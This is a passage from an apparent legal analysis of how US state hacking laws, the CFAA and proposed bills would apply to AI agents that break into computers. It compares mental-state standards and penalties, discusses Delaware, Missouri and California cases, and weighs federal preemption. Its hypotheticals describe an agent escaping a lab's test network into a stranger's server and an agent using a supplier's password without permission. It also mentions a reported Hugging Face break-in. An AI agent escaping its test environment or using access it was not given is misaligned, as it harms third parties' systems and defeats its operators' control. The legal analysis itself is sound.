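|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware § 934 | Disrupting services | Intent or recklessness | No | 1 to 8 years, depending on damage | Yes | None |
| Connecticut § 53a-251(d) | Disrupting services | Intent or recklessness | No | 6 months to 20 years, depending on damage | Yes | None |
| Arizona § 13-2316(A)(4) | Disrupting services | Recklessness | No | 3.75 years; 12.5 for critical infrastructure | None in the section | None |
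| New Hampshire 638:17(III) | Disrupting services | Knowledge or recklessness | No | 1 to 15 years, depending on damage | None in the chapter | None |
| Illinois 17-51(a)(4) | Inserting a harmful program | Knowledge; reason to know of the harmful content | No, but the insertion must be unauthorized | 3 years | Yes | None |
| California § 502(c)(2) | Copying or taking data | Knowledge | Access, though only the copying need be without permission | 3 years | Yes | None |
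| New York § 156.05 | Using or entering a computer | Knowledge | Yes | Just under 1 year | None in the article | None |
| Texas § 33.02(a) | Entering a computer | Knowledge | Yes | 180 days; more for some targets | Yes | None |
| Missouri § 569.095 | Taking or altering data, or examining information about someone | Knowledge; belief in permission must be reasonable | For some conduct | 1 year; 4 for some frauds | Yes | None |
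| CFAA § 1030(a)(5)(B) | Entering and causing damage | Intent to enter; recklessness about damage | Yes | 1 year; 5 with a listed harm | Yes, with most listed harms | None |
| Hawley–Murphy operator clause | Running an agent that hacks | Knowledge and recklessness, in an unclear combination | By the agent | Not announced | Yes | None reported |
| Hawley–Murphy developer clause | Building an agent without reasonable safeguards | Knowledge or reason to know that it can hack | Unclear | Not announced | Yes | None reported |

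Published summaries of these laws can be wrong. USLegal, for example, gives "knowingly" as the mental state for New Hampshire's computer crimes, but under the code, recklessness is enough for three of them. The same summary reports no civil claim.

The last column would look better for security researchers if it included Washington. That state's cybercrime law excludes "white hat security research", roughly the good-faith testing that the Justice Department's policy describes, from its definition of access without authorization. Unlike the policy, the exclusion binds the courts. Washington also treats access as unauthorized only when someone gets past a technical barrier, as Aaron's Law would have done for the CFAA.

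Other states have protected people in narrower ways. Arizona has a separate offence of publishing confidential computer-security information. The Arizona Revised Statutes' *Unauthorized release of proprietary or confidential computer security information; exceptions; classification* (2010) exempts researchers who release warnings from that offence, but not from computer tampering. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 147* would have protected employees who used their normal access to gather evidence that an employer had broken employment law. The exception is not in the current code, and it would not have covered reckless disruption or outside researchers.

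### Case A in Connecticut, Illinois and California

In case A, nobody at the laboratory knew that the test network was open. The engineers are innocent in Connecticut because they neither knew that the agent would enter a system without permission nor consciously disregarded that risk. They are also innocent in Illinois because they never knowingly entered the stranger's computer or put a program on it. In California, they could argue that they knowingly accessed only their own dummy targets.

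Suppose one engineer had noticed the open connection, understood that the agent might get out and started the test anyway. In Connecticut, she might be guilty of recklessly taking data if a court accepted that copying is taking. If the agent had also crashed the stranger's server, the prosecutor would not need that argument, because reckless disruption would be enough. The engineer would still have a good defence in California, which requires knowledge. Illinois would also be difficult for the prosecutor, because even if the agent had uploaded a harmful program to the stranger's machine, the engineer had not knowingly put it there. The phrase "reason to know" would help prove only that she should have realised what the program could do.

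Of the state laws in the table, Missouri's comes closest to making the engineers guilty on the original facts. A prosecutor could argue that they knowingly had the agent take data and had no reasonable grounds to think they were entitled to take it, because they never checked the connection. The defence would reply that they did not knowingly take anything from a stranger. That dispute would not arise under the Hawley–Murphy developer clause, and the laboratory would probably be guilty. The clause would therefore go further than even the strictest of these states' laws, which generally require awareness of the danger.

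### Prosecutions and reported cases

Few published decisions deal with the recklessness clauses. Connecticut's official code lists court decisions under each section. After more than 35 years, § 53a-251 has one entry, a bare citation to a case in the state's appellate court. The section on possession of firearms by felons, in the same part of the code, has dozens.

The best-documented Delaware case is *Base Optics v. Liu*, a business dispute that the law firm Morris James describes. A one-third owner of a company had changed the passwords to some of its email accounts, read messages and forwarded them to her own account. She admitted all this but denied that it was a computer offence. The company relied on four sections of the code, but the court considered only § 934. It found that she had violated that section, presumably because the new passwords kept others out. The word "recklessly"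 made no difference, because she had changed the passwords deliberately.

In *Work Capital v. AlphaOne* (2020), an asset manager sued its back-office contractor for breach of contract and later added a claim under Delaware's computer-offences law. Morris James (2020) cites the decision to show that a plaintiff may have a statutory remedy for computer misuse as well as a contractual one. Companies have often used the CFAA in the same way against former employees and business partners. Delaware makes the claim attractive by providing legal fees for successful plaintiffs and triple damages for wilful and malicious conduct.

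Missouri provides a better-known example of an overly broad law, though the case did not involve recklessness. In October 2021 Josh Renaud, a reporter at the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, found that a state website exposed teachers' Social Security numbers in its pages' source code, which any browser can display. The newspaper told the state and held the story until officials had fixed the problem. Governor Mike Parson called it hacking and asked for a prosecution. The county prosecutor declined to bring charges in February 2022, though he thought there was an argument that someone had broken the law. The law was vague about what counted as permission, and its offence of examining information about another person was very broad.

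These cases are weak evidence that a recklessness clause does no harm. They show that Connecticut has had one for four decades without a visible series of absurd appeals. But appeals are a small part of what prosecutors do, since many defendants plead guilty and threats of prosecution seldom reach a court. More importantly, few defendants suited a recklessness charge before software agents, because prosecutors could usually charge a deliberate break-in instead. As agents spread, a clause that prosecutors ignored for decades could become useful to them.

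### New moves in California and Florida

States have responded to AI agents mainly through civil law. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added § 1714.46 to the Civil Code. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still contest causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or blame other people.

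In case B, AB 316 would stop both the small firm and the software company from escaping a negligence suit by saying that the agent chose to use the supplier's password. The supplier would still have to prove that one of them had been careless. The law helps the supplier even less with a claim under § 502, because that offence requires knowledge. A laboratory that says "we did not know" is denying part of what the plaintiff has to prove, and AB 316 only stops it from blaming the AI's autonomy.

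California's attorney general has also investigated OpenAI, and the state sued in November. Its allegations of lost control and missed warnings describe carelessness or recklessness, but do not by themselves establish the knowledge that § 502 requires. California's Unfair Competition Law would suit these allegations better because it lets the attorney general seek court orders and civil penalties for unfair business practices without proving that anyone intended harm. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an advocacy group that sued OpenAI under § 502 in September, may not be eligible to bring its claim, because the section gives a civil claim to owners and lessees of computers or data who suffer damage or loss.

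The Florida attorney general's proposal would impose criminal liability and is much broader. It is based on § 777.011 of the Florida Statutes, under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. Forkast reports that AI systems would be judged by their words and actions, and that liability could extend to those who own, control, distribute or profit from them.

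Aiding and abetting fits a chatbot that tells a burglar how to disable an alarm, but it fits a rogue agent badly because there has to be a crime to assist. In case A, no human set out to commit one, so a prosecutor would have to treat the agent as the criminal and the laboratory as its helper. Florida courts also ordinarily require a helper to have intended the crime. If the proposal kept that requirement, few companies would be convicted. Without it, the volunteer in case C could be liable as a distributor for whatever a stranger did with his code. The Hawley–Murphy bill at least requires knowing, or having reason to know, something about what the agent can do.

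Three state legislators, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, have instead asked AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact. In their call on 4 September, they described the Hugging Face break-in as a "warning shot" (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). A pact would not change any of the three states' hacking laws.

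### How federal and state laws coexist

The CFAA does not expressly displace state law, and a company can ordinarily obey both by keeping its agents out of other people's computers. State and federal prosecutors can charge the same act. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Gamble v. United States* (2019) that the constitutional ban on double jeopardy does not prevent this, because each government enforces its own law. Some states limit second prosecutions by statute, and the Justice Department generally avoids repeating a state case unless an important federal interest remains.

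State laws also reach beyond state borders. Delaware and Connecticut treat an offence as committed in the state if the accessed computer is there, or if any act furthering the offence occurred there. A Californian laboratory whose agent breaks into servers in ten states could therefore face ten different statutes. Because the laboratory does not know in advance where a stray agent will go, in practice it would have to plan for the strictest statute. That weakens the claim that a federal recklessness standard would be a sudden change for large laboratories. It would still be a real change for an operator whose agent only copied files in a state that requires knowledge.

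A federal law on AI could remove some of these differences through preemption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. An order cannot repeal those laws, but Congress could override them. Murphy, who wants a new federal offence for agents, opposes that approach. According to a press release archived by Capitol Releases, he and Senator Brian Schatz are sponsoring a bill to reverse what they call Trump's moratorium on state AI laws, and its House sponsors include Representatives Don Beyer and Ted Lieu. Hawley's product-liability bill has a section on preemption, according to the contents list of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*.

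The effect of federal preemption on state hacking laws would depend on its exceptions. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI, but exempted provisions that carry a criminal penalty. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. If the ban had become law, states would have kept their harshest remedy, criminal prosecution, so Arizona could still have prosecuted a company for recklessly running an agent. AB 316, one of the mildest remedies, only affects civil suits and might have become unenforceable.

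The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, the federal law on commercial email, offers a better model. It overrides state rules specific to commercial email, so Delaware's negligence offence is probably unenforceable in most cases. But it preserves general state laws on trespass, contract and civil wrongs, and state laws on fraud and computer crime. A similar clause for AI would leave Delaware's § 934 and California's § 502 in place, since neither mentions AI. It would leave unclear whether AB 316 survives, because that law is specific to AI but changes the rules for ordinary lawsuits. Congress would need to address it expressly.

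A safe harbour for research in the CFAA would not by itself protect testers from state hacking laws. A tester who met all its conditions could still face a felony charge in Arizona if his agent knocked a server offline. Congress could prevent that by making the safe harbour a defence to state charges and private suits over the same test, while letting the server's owner recover the cost of repairs.
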